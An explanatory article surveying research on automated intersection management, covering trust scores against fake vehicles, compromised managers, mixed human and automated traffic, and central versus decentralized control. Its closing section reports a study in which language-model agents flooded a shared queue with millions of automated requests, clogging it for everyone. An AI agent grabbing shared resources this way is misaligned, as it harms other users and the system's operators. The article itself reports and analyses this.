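In the simulations, each passed check earned 0.6 points, while a failed check carried a penalty of between 1 and 1,000 points. Suppose that each update keeps 90 per cent of the earlier evidence, the constant is negligible, and the other cars are fully trusted. A car that has passed every check for a long time then has 24 points of good evidence and a trust score of 1. The table shows what happens if it fails one check once.

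| Failed check | Penalty | Trust after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars see it | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Starting position | 100 | 0.19 |
| Physically possible movement | 50 | 0.32 |
| Distances and limits | 1 | 0.96 |

The coordinator trusts a car whose score is at least 0.9. With these numbers, a car that breaks a distance rule stays trusted until its third violation in a row. The updates are milliseconds apart, so the delay is short.

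If the car ahead has a low score, the coordinator makes the next car keep its distance from earlier cars as well, back to the nearest trustworthy one. In the example, car 4 must stay clear of both car 3 and car 1, so moving car 3 no longer causes a crash. Ahmad and colleagues proved that this prevents the collisions if the penalties are high enough to lower the score in time. The coordinator can also move cars with low scores to the end of the queue, which reduced the real cars' average travel time and fuel consumption when 2 to 15 per cent of the cars were invented.

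A real car can delay other cars without lying. Ahmad and colleagues simulated two to eight "uncooperative" vehicles, which drove abnormally slowly, in three of the eight lanes. Because the cars crossed in order of arrival, average travel time was between 270 and about 300 seconds. The coordinator then looked for slow cars that no other slow car was holding up, and let the other lanes go first. This cut the average to at most 74 seconds. The rule depends only on how the cars move, so it works the same way whether the driver agent is sabotaging traffic or the engine is failing.

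### Why a fault can look like an attack

A manager usually cannot tell a faulty car from a dishonest one, because its only evidence is their messages and movements. A car whose positioning system is off by ten metres sends the same messages as one that deliberately misreports its position by ten metres, and both cars' messages carry valid signatures.

The difference between a fault and an attack is easier to see over time. A broken sensor fails regardless of how much harm the failure will do, whereas an attacker, as Keijzer and colleagues point out, tries to do great harm while minimizing the chance of detection. Tests with random faults can therefore make a protocol look safer than it would be under attack. A system that excludes every suspicious car will also exclude honest ones that need repair.

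Whether a car fails a check because of a fault or an attack hardly matters in the next few seconds, because other cars must stay clear of it either way. The cause matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to repair the car or revoke its certificate. A trust score doesn't distinguish between the two. In the example above, a car that fails the movement check once returns to a score of 0.9 after 28 updates without another failure, whether the cause was a brief sensor fault or an attacker who has stopped for now.

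### A combined attack and a wrongly accused car

A year later, several of the same researchers exposed a gap in the 2023 scheme. In *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Trust-Aware Robust Event-Triggered Control*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024) simulated an attack that combined an invented vehicle with errors in the data passed between the cars and the coordinator. The errors were small enough to pass the usual tests for bad data. The attack caused a collision under the 2023 scheme but not under the one proposed in the 2024 paper.

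The new scheme adds enough space between cars to cover the largest error that could go undetected. If positions can be wrong by 0.5 metres and speeds by 0.5 metres a second, a car must leave an extra 1.9 metres. One metre covers the position errors of the two cars, and the other 0.9 metres covers the error in the following car's speed over its reaction time of 1.8 seconds.

Every car starts with a trust score of zero, and other cars can approach it less cautiously as its score rises. In a simulation with 30 cars, the average travel time was 25.0 seconds with trust scores and 30.1 seconds with a controller that was equally cautious towards every car.

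If a car's score stays below 0.9 and does not rise for a set period, the coordinator treats the car as a suspected fake. Because ignoring a real car would be dangerous, another car may disregard the suspect only if the suspect should be within range of its sensors and they do not detect it. Traffic can therefore drive through the reported position of an invented car, but still keeps its distance from a real car whose score is wrong.

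The proof that wrongly accused cars stay safe assumes that the sensors detect them. Ahmad and colleagues also simulated less accurate sensors. As detection accuracy rose from 85 to 95 per cent, the share of runs without a collision rose from 95 to 99.96 per cent. At 85 per cent accuracy, one wrongful accusation in 20 led to a collision. Dense fog could make collisions more likely by blinding many cars' sensors at once.

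The fallback works because a car takes up space that other cars can observe. It does not protect against a dishonest coordinator, but both studies assume the coordinator is honest. The 2024 paper argues that decentralized control is more secure because an attacker can target only a limited number of cars. But one coordinator still calculates all the trust scores and tells each car which others to avoid.

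### When the manager is compromised

Some attacks on roadside equipment are easy to detect because the false message contradicts itself. In a scenario from *SECREDAS* (2023), a hacked traffic light broadcasts green for every direction. Software can detect this by checking whether conflicting directions are green at the same time. The check would fail if the attacker could send each road a different message, because each message would look reasonable on its own.

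Other lies can be detected only by comparing them with the real world. *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021) describes a hacked roadside unit that reports a pedestrian in the wrong place. If the unit reports that a waiting pedestrian is in the road, the car may stop unnecessarily and endanger the traffic behind it. If the unit reports that a crossing pedestrian is at the kerb, the car may hit that person. When the car detects the attack, it ignores the unit's data and relies on its own sensors.

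Trust scores can also be applied to roadside units. *A Trust-Based Malicious RSU Detection Mechanism in Edge-Enabled Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2022) reports that its method detected about 92 per cent of malicious units, even when some vehicles were dishonest too. Missing the other 8 per cent would be a serious problem at a crossing where a single unit directs every car. Detection also has to be fast, because a car needs only a few seconds to cross, but the 2011 proposal to revoke certificates relies on many reports gathered over a long time.

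Kang and colleagues designed a system in which cars check the manager's plans before following them. The manager signs each batch of plans and sends it to every car with a digital fingerprint of the previous batch. Each car checks the signature and the fingerprint, and calculates whether any plans in the new or earlier batches would cause a collision. If a batch assigns the same tile to two cars, every recipient can find the conflict. If the manager sends the two cars different batches, they can discover the mismatch by comparing what they received.

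A car that finds a problem stops following the manager, warns the others and either pulls over or takes the safest route out. The other cars can check the disputed plans themselves, so they do not have to trust the warning.

The cars also watch each other with their sensors and report any car that departs from its plan. The manager checks a report with its own cameras or asks cars near the suspect. If most of those cars confirm the report, the manager starts an evacuation and asks a second group of cars about the report, in case the first group lied. If the manager does not respond, the car that made the report leaves on its own and warns the others.

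Kang and colleagues tested the system in simulation with up to ten malicious vehicles. False accusations against an honest manager never caused an unnecessary evacuation. False accusations against an honest car caused one in 5 per cent of cases with ten malicious vehicles and an honest manager. If the manager was also compromised, the figure was 9 per cent with five malicious vehicles and 14 per cent with ten. These figures are rough, since each setting had only ten rounds. By default, the cars and the manager could sense vehicles up to 305 metres away, which buildings would prevent at many city intersections.

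The cars' checks on the plans protect safety but not liveness or fairness. A compromised manager could delay everybody or always serve one company's cars first, and each plan would still pass the checks because no plans would conflict.

The system also depends on most vehicles being honest. Kang and colleagues give an example with 20 vehicles near a crossing, where an attacker needs 11 to win a majority vote. They assume each vehicle has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised and in the right place. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 11 meet both conditions is 0.1¹¹, or one in 100 billion. But vehicles of the same model run the same software. If most of the 20 vehicles shared a flaw, and there were a one in 1,000 chance that an attacker could use it to control them all, a dishonest majority would be about 100 million times more likely than in this calculation.

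## Simulations that mix human drivers with automated vehicles

A human-driven car sends the intersection manager no Request, so the manager has to predict when the car will arrive and whether it will turn. Signatures and trust scores don't help here, because they apply only to what a vehicle sends. Even a driver willing to follow an assigned arrival time could not keep to it as precisely as a computer. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) gives typical human reaction times as 0.7 to 2.0 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 10 to 28 metres. The paper also notes that not all drivers obey traffic rules.

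In 2020, Zhong and colleagues found that signal-free designs were, with few exceptions, incompatible with human-driven vehicles. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Technical Report*, make much the same criticism of the research that followed Dresner and Stone's 2008 paper.

### Lights for people, reservations for machines

Dresner and Stone (2007), in *Sharing the Road*, kept the traffic lights for human drivers and put them under the manager's control. Their 2008 paper develops the same design. Because the manager does not know where human drivers are, it assumes that there is one "anywhere one could be". When an automated car sends a Request, the manager works out what colour the light for its lane will be when it arrives:

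- If the light will be green, the manager confirms the reservation.
- If it will be yellow, the manager refuses.
- If it will be red, the manager checks the tiles on the car's path as usual, and it also refuses if a car from a lane with a green or yellow light could use one of them.

In the earlier example with four tiles, suppose the road from the south has a green light. A human driver there might go straight, turn left or turn right, and these paths together cover at least the southeast, northeast and northwest tiles. An automated car at a red light can therefore use only the southwest tile, which allows just a right turn from the west.

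The pattern of the lights determines how much space is left for automated cars. Dresner and Stone tested two patterns at a crossing with three lanes on each approach. "All-Lanes" gives all the lanes on one approach a green light together, much like an ordinary signal, and automated cars facing a red light can then only turn right. "Single-Lane" gives a green light to one lane at a time. This leaves more tiles free for automated cars, but a human driver gets a green light in only one of every twelve phases.

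At a crossing with no human drivers and no lights, the average delay reached only 0.35 seconds in heavier traffic. Under All-Lanes, the average delay fell slightly as the share of human drivers dropped from 100 to 50 and then 10 per cent, on a graph that runs from 14 to 24 seconds. When half the drivers were human, the human drivers waited a little longer than the automated cars but no longer than at an ordinary light.

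The large improvement came with Single-Lane, which Dresner and Stone reserved for traffic with fewer than 10 per cent human drivers. With 5 per cent human drivers, the average delay fell sharply, but in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than at an ordinary signal. Dresner and Stone argued that the benefit to the other 95 per cent far outweighed these longer waits.

Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, gave less weight to the gains under All-Lanes, which they attributed to automated cars turning right on red. Human drivers in the United States are generally allowed to do this anyway. If this explanation is correct, the system has little or no advantage over ordinary signals once more than 10 per cent of drivers are human.

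Results from Dresner's 2009 thesis suggest that the limit is less sharp. Over 72 simulated hours, the amount of traffic varied and the human share changed every hour to a random value between 0 and 25 per cent, averaging about 12 per cent. The average delay was 57.70 seconds with All-Lanes and 48.30 seconds with Single-Lane, although hours with very few human drivers may account for much of the difference. When the human share was above 25 per cent, All-Lanes was better in all but the lightest traffic.

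Switching between the two patterns worked better than using either alone. Dresner trained a neural network to choose a pattern from the automated cars' messages, which change when those cars are stuck behind a human driver at a red light. In tests on the training data, the network chose the better pattern about 83 per cent of the time. A manager that used the network every 30 seconds cut the average delay to 41.05 seconds. A wrong choice lengthens delays but does not endanger anyone, because both patterns keep the human drivers' possible paths clear.

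### Detecting the human drivers

Keeping every possible path clear wastes the space on paths nobody is using. Sharon and Stone's protocol, Hybrid Autonomous Intersection Management, therefore adds detectors that count the vehicles approaching in each lane. A path with a green light is "active" if a human-driven car is on it or in the lane leading to it. The manager rejects requests that conflict with active paths, but it can let automated cars use the space on the other green paths.

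The detectors cannot tell who is driving, so the manager compares two numbers for each lane:

vehicles detected > vehicles that have sent requests → assume a human driver

If the detectors count three cars in a lane and only two have sent requests, the manager keeps all the green paths from that lane clear. If a request from an automated car gets lost, the manager treats that car as human-driven, and the only consequence is delay.

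Sharon and Stone write that this rule never mistakes a human driver for an automated car, but that is true only if detected vehicles and requests are counted over the same stretch of road. Suppose the detectors cover the last 90 metres before the intersection, and automated cars can send requests from 200 metres away. With a human driver at 50 metres and an automated car at 150 metres, the manager counts one detected vehicle and one request, so it registers no human driver. Sharon and Stone give the detectors time to work by granting reservations no more than 3.5 seconds ahead, but their counting rule has no such limit. The manager could avoid this error by ignoring requests from cars that are still beyond the detectors' range, but an attacker could still hide a human driver by sending a request for an invented car.

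The protocol also requires human drivers to stay in their lane once they are within range of the detectors, but the manager cannot enforce this.

In simulation, automated cars had shorter delays even when they made up 1 per cent of traffic. Congestion did not improve until their share exceeded 10 per cent. The table shows how many vehicles crossed per hour when 7,200 per hour tried to. Under the strict rule, each lane allows only one movement, such as a left turn. The flexible rule adds two options across the three lanes, and the liberal rule adds four.

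| Turning rules | No automated cars | 1% automated | 5% automated | 10% automated | 50% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict for all | 4,989 | 5,013 | 5,029 | 5,065 | 5,367 |
| Flexible for all | 6,242 | 6,239 | 6,269 | 6,309 | 6,514 |
| Strict for humans, liberal for automated | 4,983 | 4,993 | 5,027 | 5,075 | 5,804 |

The turning rules affected the number of crossings more than automation did. With no automated cars, switching every driver from the strict rule to the flexible one raised the number of crossings by 25 per cent. Automating half the cars under the strict rule raised it by less than 8 per cent.

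Sharon and Stone recommend the rules in the last row of the table for a city that wants to encourage people to buy automated cars, because these rules give such cars the largest advantage. But when 10 per cent of vehicles are automated, about 1,200 fewer vehicles an hour get across under these rules than under the flexible rule.

The 2017 protocol works only when the timing of light changes is known in advance. *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022) extended it to lights that adjust to traffic by calculating safe limits for when the lights could change.

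### Robot vehicles that hold back traffic

A different approach removes the traffic lights and uses automated cars to regulate the other vehicles. In *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train these cars, which they call robot vehicles. Their simulations recreated real traffic at complex intersections in Colorado Springs.

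Within 30 metres of the intersection, each robot repeatedly chooses between Stop and Go. Its choice depends on the queue length and average wait in each of eight traffic streams, which cars are already inside the intersection, and its distance from the line. A robot that chooses Stop holds back every car behind it, so human drivers stop without needing a message. The robots share one trained policy but decide separately, and an automatic emergency brake overrides the policy if a collision is imminent.

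Without robot vehicles or traffic lights, congestion formed at 200 vehicles an hour. When 5 per cent of the vehicles were robots, an average of one every 103 seconds, there was no congestion at 700 vehicles an hour. Robots outperformed traffic lights in most cases once their share reached about 60 per cent, and at one intersection they cut the average wait by 25.9 per cent at a 70 per cent share and by 40.7 per cent at 90 per cent. A small share of robots can therefore keep traffic moving at an intersection that has lost its lights, but this does not justify removing working lights.

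The figure of 200 vehicles an hour casts some doubt on the comparison. That is one vehicle every 18 seconds, which real drivers taking turns at a stop sign should manage easily. The robots may be making up for a weakness in the simulated drivers that real people do not have.

The robots coped with losing 20 per cent of their messages, and with a sudden drop in their share of traffic from 90 to 50 per cent. But only robots report queues, so a long queue without a robot in it could go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the queue estimates may be too low when most vehicles are human-driven.

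Results for a whole network are more erratic. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 14 intersections in the same city, some with lights and some controlled by robot vehicles. With lights at all 14, the average wait was 6.17 seconds. The wait fell to 5.09 seconds when 80 per cent of vehicles were robots and they controlled eight of the intersections. When half the vehicles were robots, the wait was 6.11 seconds with eight robot-controlled intersections, 7.92 with six and 7.02 with ten.

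In *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fan (2025) measured collisions in a 14-intersection network where robot vehicles made up as little as 20 per cent of traffic. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that collided at least once in 1,000-second runs with about 7,900 vehicles.

| Robot share | Baseline | 4 robot-run intersections | 8 robot-run | 12 robot-run |
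|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.89 | 3.14 | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| 40% | 4.43 | 3.39 | 1.95 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 3.92 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 2.82 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Fan concludes that robots make intersections safer than conventional signals do. This is hard to accept because about one vehicle in 15 crashed within 17 minutes in the baseline, which happens in no real city. A simulation that exaggerates collisions this much under ordinary control is a poor guide to how many the robots would prevent. Adding robots also doesn't always reduce collisions. In the table, with eight robot-run intersections, doubling the robot share from 20 to 40 per cent raised the collision rate from 1.48 to 1.95 per cent.

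The robots in both studies learn from a score that rewards them for letting long-waiting traffic go and is meant to penalize conflicts. (Fan's printed formula rewards collisions because it multiplies two negative numbers, but this is presumably a misprint.) A penalty discourages collisions but does not rule them out.

### How the simulated people drive

The human drivers in these simulations are simple programs. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, they stay two seconds behind the car in front, steer with the same software as the automated cars, and stop at a yellow or red light whenever they can. Dresner and Stone list running red lights among the top three causes of fatal collisions, but none of their simulated drivers does it by choice. A real driver who ran a red light could meet an automated car that had a reservation and was ignoring its sensors, as in the breakdown experiment.

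Fan and Liu and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the car in front:

acceleration = maximum acceleration × [1 − (speed ÷ desired speed)⁴ − (desired gap ÷ actual gap)²]

The desired gap grows with the driver's speed and with how fast the driver is closing in on the car in front. Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 metres a second, wants to travel at 15, and is following at twice the desired gap. The formula gives 1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55, so the driver accelerates at 55 per cent of the maximum.

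The formula describes driving in a queue reasonably well, but it has no term for experience, so a simulated driver who has met a thousand automated cars behaves exactly as before. Real drivers might learn that such cars always brake, and pull out in front of them. An automated car with an emergency brake would then repeatedly lose its turn, while one that relied on its reservation might not brake at all. Drivers might also lose patience with an automated car that stopped for no visible reason, and steer around it.

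None of these experiments tests such behaviour, so their delay figures apply only to people who never change how they drive. An undated Robohub article offers some evidence that caution causes trouble on real roads. It describes trial vehicles that often sat "paralyzed" at stops where human drivers settle who goes first by eye contact and gestures. Better evidence has to come from places where robotaxis drive among people every day.

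The simulations also treat each car as either human-driven or automated. *Persistent Human Control in a Reservation-Based Autonomous Intersection Protocol* points out that the main reservation protocols, including Sharon and Stone's, do not account for a driver who keeps some control of a semi-automated car while crossing. Such a car could get a reservation and then miss it because its driver braked.

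### Pedestrians and cyclists

Dresner and Stone proposed ordinary push-buttons for pedestrians and cyclists. Pressing one notifies the manager, and the signal then allows enough time to cross. They wrote that this extension "follows naturally" from the one for human drivers, but their experiments on delay include only vehicles.

Letting a pedestrian cross could delay traffic considerably. At 1.2 metres a second, a person needs about 17 seconds to walk across six 3.5-metre lanes. At 2.5 vehicles a second, the top of the range in Dresner and Stone's delay comparison for a crossing of this size, more than 40 vehicles would arrive in that time. Many would have to wait, which would matter a great deal in a system whose average delay is a third of a second.

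Cyclists create a different problem for Sharon and Stone's protocol. If a bicycle is too small to trigger the detector, the manager may register the lane as empty and let an automated car cross the cyclist's path. The 2008 design avoids this because it keeps every green path clear whether or not the manager has detected anybody. That design still needs a yellow light long enough for a bicycle to leave the crossing. A cyclist at 5 metres a second takes five seconds to travel 25 metres, while a car at 25 metres a second takes one.

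In Wang and colleagues' main design, the robots track only vehicles going straight or turning left. Right-turning cars go freely because they barely affect the flow of traffic, but they cross the path of pedestrians. A second version also controls right turns and performed about as well. Some researchers have begun to include pedestrians. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) cites work by Poudel and others that uses reinforcement learning to manage pedestrians and vehicles together.

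## Comparisons of central and decentralized intersection control

An intersection used only by automated cars doesn't strictly need a manager, because only pedestrians and human drivers need a signal or a detector there. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of the computing power and radio capacity needed to answer many requests quickly. Dresner estimated that the hardware would cost a few thousand dollars, about the same as a standard traffic signal, but most small intersections have no signal.

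Under central control, one program receives every request and settles each conflict once. But the whole intersection depends on that program, which Zhong and colleagues say makes it a worthwhile target for attackers. They also doubt that radio links could handle thousands of nearby vehicles.

Cars that decide among themselves need no equipment at the crossing, but they have to agree over an unreliable channel and often over longer distances. A car 200 metres from the manager at the crossing may be 400 metres from a car approaching on the opposite side. Dresner cites radios with a range of 300 metres or more, so two such cars might have to drive closer before either receives the other's claim.

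### The same crossing with and without a manager

In 2008, VanMiddlesworth and colleagues compared their claim protocol with a four-way stop and a traffic light at a simulated crossing with one lane in each direction, but they did not include the managed protocol. Dresner simulated both the claim and managed protocols a year later in a newer program. The table shows his per-lane figures as totals for the four lanes.

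| Control | Delay in light traffic | Traffic it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Four-way stop (2008) | about 3 s | 0.35 cars per second |
| Traffic light (2008) | about 18 s | more than 0.5 |
| Claims (2008, workshop paper) | near zero | about 0.4 |
| Claims (2008, short paper) | near zero | about 0.7 |
| Claims (2009) | low | about 0.32 |
| Reservations with a manager (2009) | low | about 0.72 |

The two 2008 papers describe almost the same experiment, and neither explains why the short version reports a much higher limit. Dresner's result supports the lower limit. The claim protocol therefore seems adequate up to about one car every three seconds, and a manager can handle roughly twice that much traffic. Dresner warned that the exact limits depend on somewhat arbitrary safety margins.

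The claim protocol reaches its limit early because a stopped car has priority over every moving one. In busy traffic, some car is nearly always waiting at the line, so all the others have to stop before they can cross. The crossing then works much like a four-way stop, except that cars whose paths don't conflict can cross together. Adding a second lane in each direction barely raised the total number of cars that could cross under the claim protocol, but it did raise the total with a manager.

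The traffic light was a weak competitor. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues chose the best of ten timing patterns, but it gave each of the four approaches its own 10 seconds of green and 3 of yellow. If cars arrive at random and stop on yellow, the average wait in light traffic is

average wait = (time without green)² ÷ (2 × length of cycle)

This gives a wait of 42² ÷ 104, or about 17 seconds. If opposite approaches had shared a green light of the same length, the wait would have been 16² ÷ 52, or about 5 seconds, although cars turning left would have needed gaps in the oncoming traffic. Lights that nobody has tuned to the traffic are a common benchmark. Zhong and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the comparisons they reviewed used fixed-time lights of this kind.

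With a central manager, message loss delays cars but doesn't make them less safe, except in the rare case where a Confirm for a changed reservation is lost. In the decentralized claim protocol, VanMiddlesworth and colleagues found that message loss had no significant effect on delay, but cars began to collide when losses were high. At 0.3 cars a second, cars collided in 5 of 1,200 half-hour runs with 40 to 60 per cent loss, and in 7 of 200 runs with 70 per cent loss.

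They reported normal behaviour below 40 per cent loss and concluded that the protocol tolerates moderate losses with no ill effects. However, the runs with 10 to 30 per cent loss total only 600 hours, or 25 days of traffic at one crossing, which is too short to rule out a collision every couple of weeks.

### How delay, messages and computation grow

Delay rises steeply in either design once traffic approaches the intersection's capacity. In simulations by Lakas and colleagues, where a central language model set the priorities, the average delay was 10.5 seconds at low load, 22.2 at medium load and 261.7 at high load. At high load, cars were stopped for only 0.34 seconds of that delay and lost the rest by driving slowly. The number of cars served rose only from 1,786 at medium load to 1,794 at high load. Traffic lights that advise cars what speed to drive served 1,806 at high load, but with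 longer delays.

With a central manager, each car needs at least a request and an answer, so 20 cars exchange at least 40 messages. Refusals add more messages and become more frequent as traffic increases. Without a manager, 20 cars broadcast only 20 claims per round, but each car has to process the other 19, for a total of 380 readings. Doubling the number of cars doubles the minimum number of messages with a manager, but roughly quadruples the number of readings without one.

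The amount of computation depends mainly on how good the crossing order has to be. Zhong and colleagues give a general form of first come, first served in which the program compares each car with those ahead of it, making 190 comparisons for 20 cars. Finding the best order is much harder, because even ten cars can cross in 3.6 million orders. One system that also optimized the cars' movements took up to five minutes for four cars, though its designers later simplified it enough to run in real time. None of the studies in the survey that reported on planning set a deadline for it, although approaching cars need an answer within seconds.

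Simple rules take little computing time by comparison. In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, identifying the human-driven car and managing the crossing took 0.2 milliseconds on average for five cars, while detecting objects with the roadside sensors took 31.6 milliseconds.

Platoons reduce both messages and computation. In *An Efficient and Scalable Controller for Cooperative Intersection Management* (2018), the lead car of each platoon negotiates for the cars behind it. An earlier version of the method scheduled only one platoon per lane, so four incoming lanes gave 24 possible crossing orders, however many cars were in each platoon. That version halved average delay compared with a stop sign. However, a lost message to a leader can hold up the whole platoon.

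Filipe, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative, Connected and Autonomous Mobility*, combined platoons with auctions for reservations, which moved most of the computation from the manager to the driver agents. They report that platoons improved both throughput and average delay. Levin and Boyles, in *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, found that much of the benefit of simple auctions came from their randomness, which gives longer queues a larger share of the crossing. The auctions may therefore matter less than they appear to, since a manager could produce that effect without bids.

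Moving computation into the cars doesn't guarantee that a design will scale. Zhong and colleagues describe a method in which each car plans its own path and exchanges times with its neighbours. It worked reliably for ten vehicles but could become intractable with more, because each car adds constraints to the others' calculations. Levin (2017), in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles*, instead had a central manager assign reservations, arguing that the exchange of requests and refusals had severely limited efficiency.

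### How efficient crossings can slow a network

A network of managed crossings is still decentralized, because each manager decides only for its own crossing. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing* (2025) warns that independent local decisions need careful design to produce good results overall. *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) works out several cases in which such decisions produce poor results overall.

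In one case, six cars drive along a main road through two crossings, and two cars on a side road meet them at the second. The manager at each crossing serves requests in the order they arrive, and a car can request a crossing only once it is on the road leading there.

| Time | Six cars on the main road | Two cars on the side road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Set out towards the first crossing | – |
| 6 s | Still approaching the first crossing | Enter the side road and request the second crossing |
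| 12 s | Pass the first crossing and request the second | Already have reservations |
| 24 s | Reach the second crossing | Reach the second crossing |

In each six-second step, the second crossing can serve either the six cars on the wide main road or the two on the narrow side road. The side-road cars requested the crossing first, so they go first, and the six main-road cars wait six seconds each, for a total delay of 36 seconds. Traffic engineers would normally time the two lights so that cars on the main road meet one green after another. The two side-road cars would then wait six seconds each, for a total of 12 seconds.

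Both managers followed their rule correctly. The second had no information about the six cars on their way, which the lights' timing would have taken into account. An auction would have made the same mistake because it also considers only requests already received. Delaying the answer would help here, but cars on a longer side road could send their requests even earlier. The manager also cannot reliably take back the side road's reservations once it has granted them.

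Efficient crossings can also attract more cars to a road than it can carry. Suppose 1,800 cars an hour choose between a main road that takes 80 seconds and a side road that takes 60 but can carry only 1,200 cars an hour. Where the roads meet again, a traffic light makes cars from the side road wait nearly 30 seconds on average, so every car takes the main road. If reservations remove that wait, every car chooses the side road, and the queue before the fork grows by 600 cars an hour. Traffic still flows freely at the crossing, so its manager has no sign of the queue. To prevent it, the manager would have to delay or charge cars from the side road even when the crossing was empty.

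Levin and colleagues obtained the mixed results from Austin, Texas, described earlier in simulations that also included a freeway. The table gives average travel times in minutes under existing controls and under first-come, first-served reservations. The percentages are shares of the predicted demand.

| Network | Demand | Existing controls | Reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main roads, five lights | 85% | 17.60 | 19.77 |
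| Two main roads, five lights | 100% | 26.38 | 32.46 |
| Freeway with ramps | 50% | 3.83 | 5.64 |
| Freeway with ramps | 70% | 5.39 | 15.56 |
| Downtown | 70% | 10.05 | 4.18 |
| Downtown | 100% | 15.46 | 7.51 |

Reservations did badly where large roads met small ones but worked well downtown, where most crossings joined similar streets. Levin and colleagues could not fully explain why most of the extra delay on the freeway network fell on cars trying to enter it. These results are stronger evidence against first come, first served than against managers in general, because a manager can imitate any traffic light.

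Dresner's simulations suggest that such network effects do not depend on having a manager. In square grids of up to nine crossings, delay per crossing mostly fell as the grid grew, because each crossing spaced out the cars for the next. In a row of crossings, delay rose because turning traffic concentrated in the middle. The pattern was similar with reservations and with claims.

One remedy is to add another layer of control. In *Combining Cooperative Re-Routing with Intersection Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Typaldos and Malikopoulos (2025) used a controller to predict when each road would become congested and reroute cars beforehand, while a lower layer coordinated the crossings. This reduced total travel time in simulation. *Optimal Placement of Reservation-Based Intersections in Urban Networks* instead looks for the best mix of reservations and ordinary signals.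 Rerouting can also work without a central controller. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing* describes a method by Vitale and Roncoli in which cars share their intended routes and adjust them to the congestion they would cause.

### When the manager stops

If an intersection manager fails, the obvious fallback is the claim protocol. By Dresner's figures, switching to it would reduce the crossing's capacity from 0.72 to 0.32 cars a second. If 0.6 cars a second kept arriving, the queue would grow by about 1,000 cars an hour. The failure would cause congestion at one crossing but no collisions, provided that all the cars switched safely.

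Switching from a central manager to the claim protocol is risky. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest that a car new to a crossing should try to contact a manager and use the claim protocol if it gets no answer. Suppose the manager crashes just after granting car A a reservation. A enters on time without broadcasting a claim. Car B, which has never used this crossing, gets no answer from a manager, receives no claims and enters too. The cars can collide even though each has followed its protocol.

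A map showing which crossings have managers would prevent B's mistake. Cars could then switch to claims only after every reservation from before the crash had expired.

### Which function is central

Many designs that their inventors call decentralized, including Zhang and Cassandras's, keep a central record of the crossing order. Zhong and colleagues found that in most studies combining vehicle control with scheduling, the cars plan their own movements but a separate layer sets the order. *Automation Of Road Intersections Using Consensus-based Auction Algorithms* (Molinari and Raisch, 2018) decentralizes both planning and ordering. The cars negotiate the order by auction, and each then plans a path that avoids cars with higher priority. *Traffic Automation in Urban Road Networks Using Consensus-based Auction Algorithms* (Molinari, Dethof and Raisch, 2018) applies the approach to road networks.

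Even the claim protocol has central elements. All the cars need the same list of compatible paths, synchronized clocks, and signed identification numbers that somebody has to issue. Asking how each function fails is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole design is central.

| Function | One agent performs it and fails | The cars perform it and fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Traffic stops, or two cars get the same tile | Two cars both go first |
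| Path planning | Moving cars lose their commands | One car misses its time |
| Identity | Fake cars with valid signatures appear at many crossings | One attacker poses as many cars |
| Emergency response | Cars keep driving into a wreck | Each car has to detect the wreck itself |

Path planning fails worst when it is central, at least if a central manager steers the cars continuously. If commands stop arriving, a car waiting for its turn can stay at the line, but a moving car that needs a new command every tenth of a second has no such default. In *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing*, a manager steered every car, and collisions increased when radio channels were scarce. A central identity authority could do wider damage if somebody stole its signing key, but this is inferred from the design, not from an experiment.

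The worst failures in ordering cars occur under decentralized control. If a central manager stops sending messages, traffic only stops, but two cars that miss each other's claims can both enter the intersection, as the collisions at high message loss show. Dresner wrote that if cars could not agree, none would enter and the intersection would work like a stop sign, but this protects them only if they notice the disagreement.

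Emergency response might fail as badly without a manager, but the tests of the claim protocol included no broken-down cars. The protocol has no message for reporting a crash. If a wrecked car does not extend its claim, the claim's exit time passes and later claims no longer conflict with it. Approaching cars can then detect the blocked crossing only with their own sensors.

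## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The driver agents in most intersection designs exchange a few kinds of message with fixed meanings. Language-model agents usually negotiate in ordinary sentences, often without a protocol. They have to work out who else is involved, whether anything needs settling, and what counts as an agreement. Hammond and colleagues add that such agents must connect the same words to the same actions, which is harder when they use different tools.

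Language-model agents also have more options than a car, which can go, slow down or stop. An agent with access to a computer can write programs and cancel or copy another agent's work. Researchers have begun to test groups of these agents in simulated workplaces, markets and games, usually with no person present to settle disputes.

### Queues, budgets and bookings

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents running on Claude, the company's language model, had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

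A single agent can raise its chance of getting the next free place by asking more often. When every agent does this, none of them gains and the requests clog the system. Dresner and Stone's protocol avoids this by limiting how often a car may ask. Anthropic gives no figure for the system's capacity, so the run shows how many requests the agents sent but not how much work those requests prevented.

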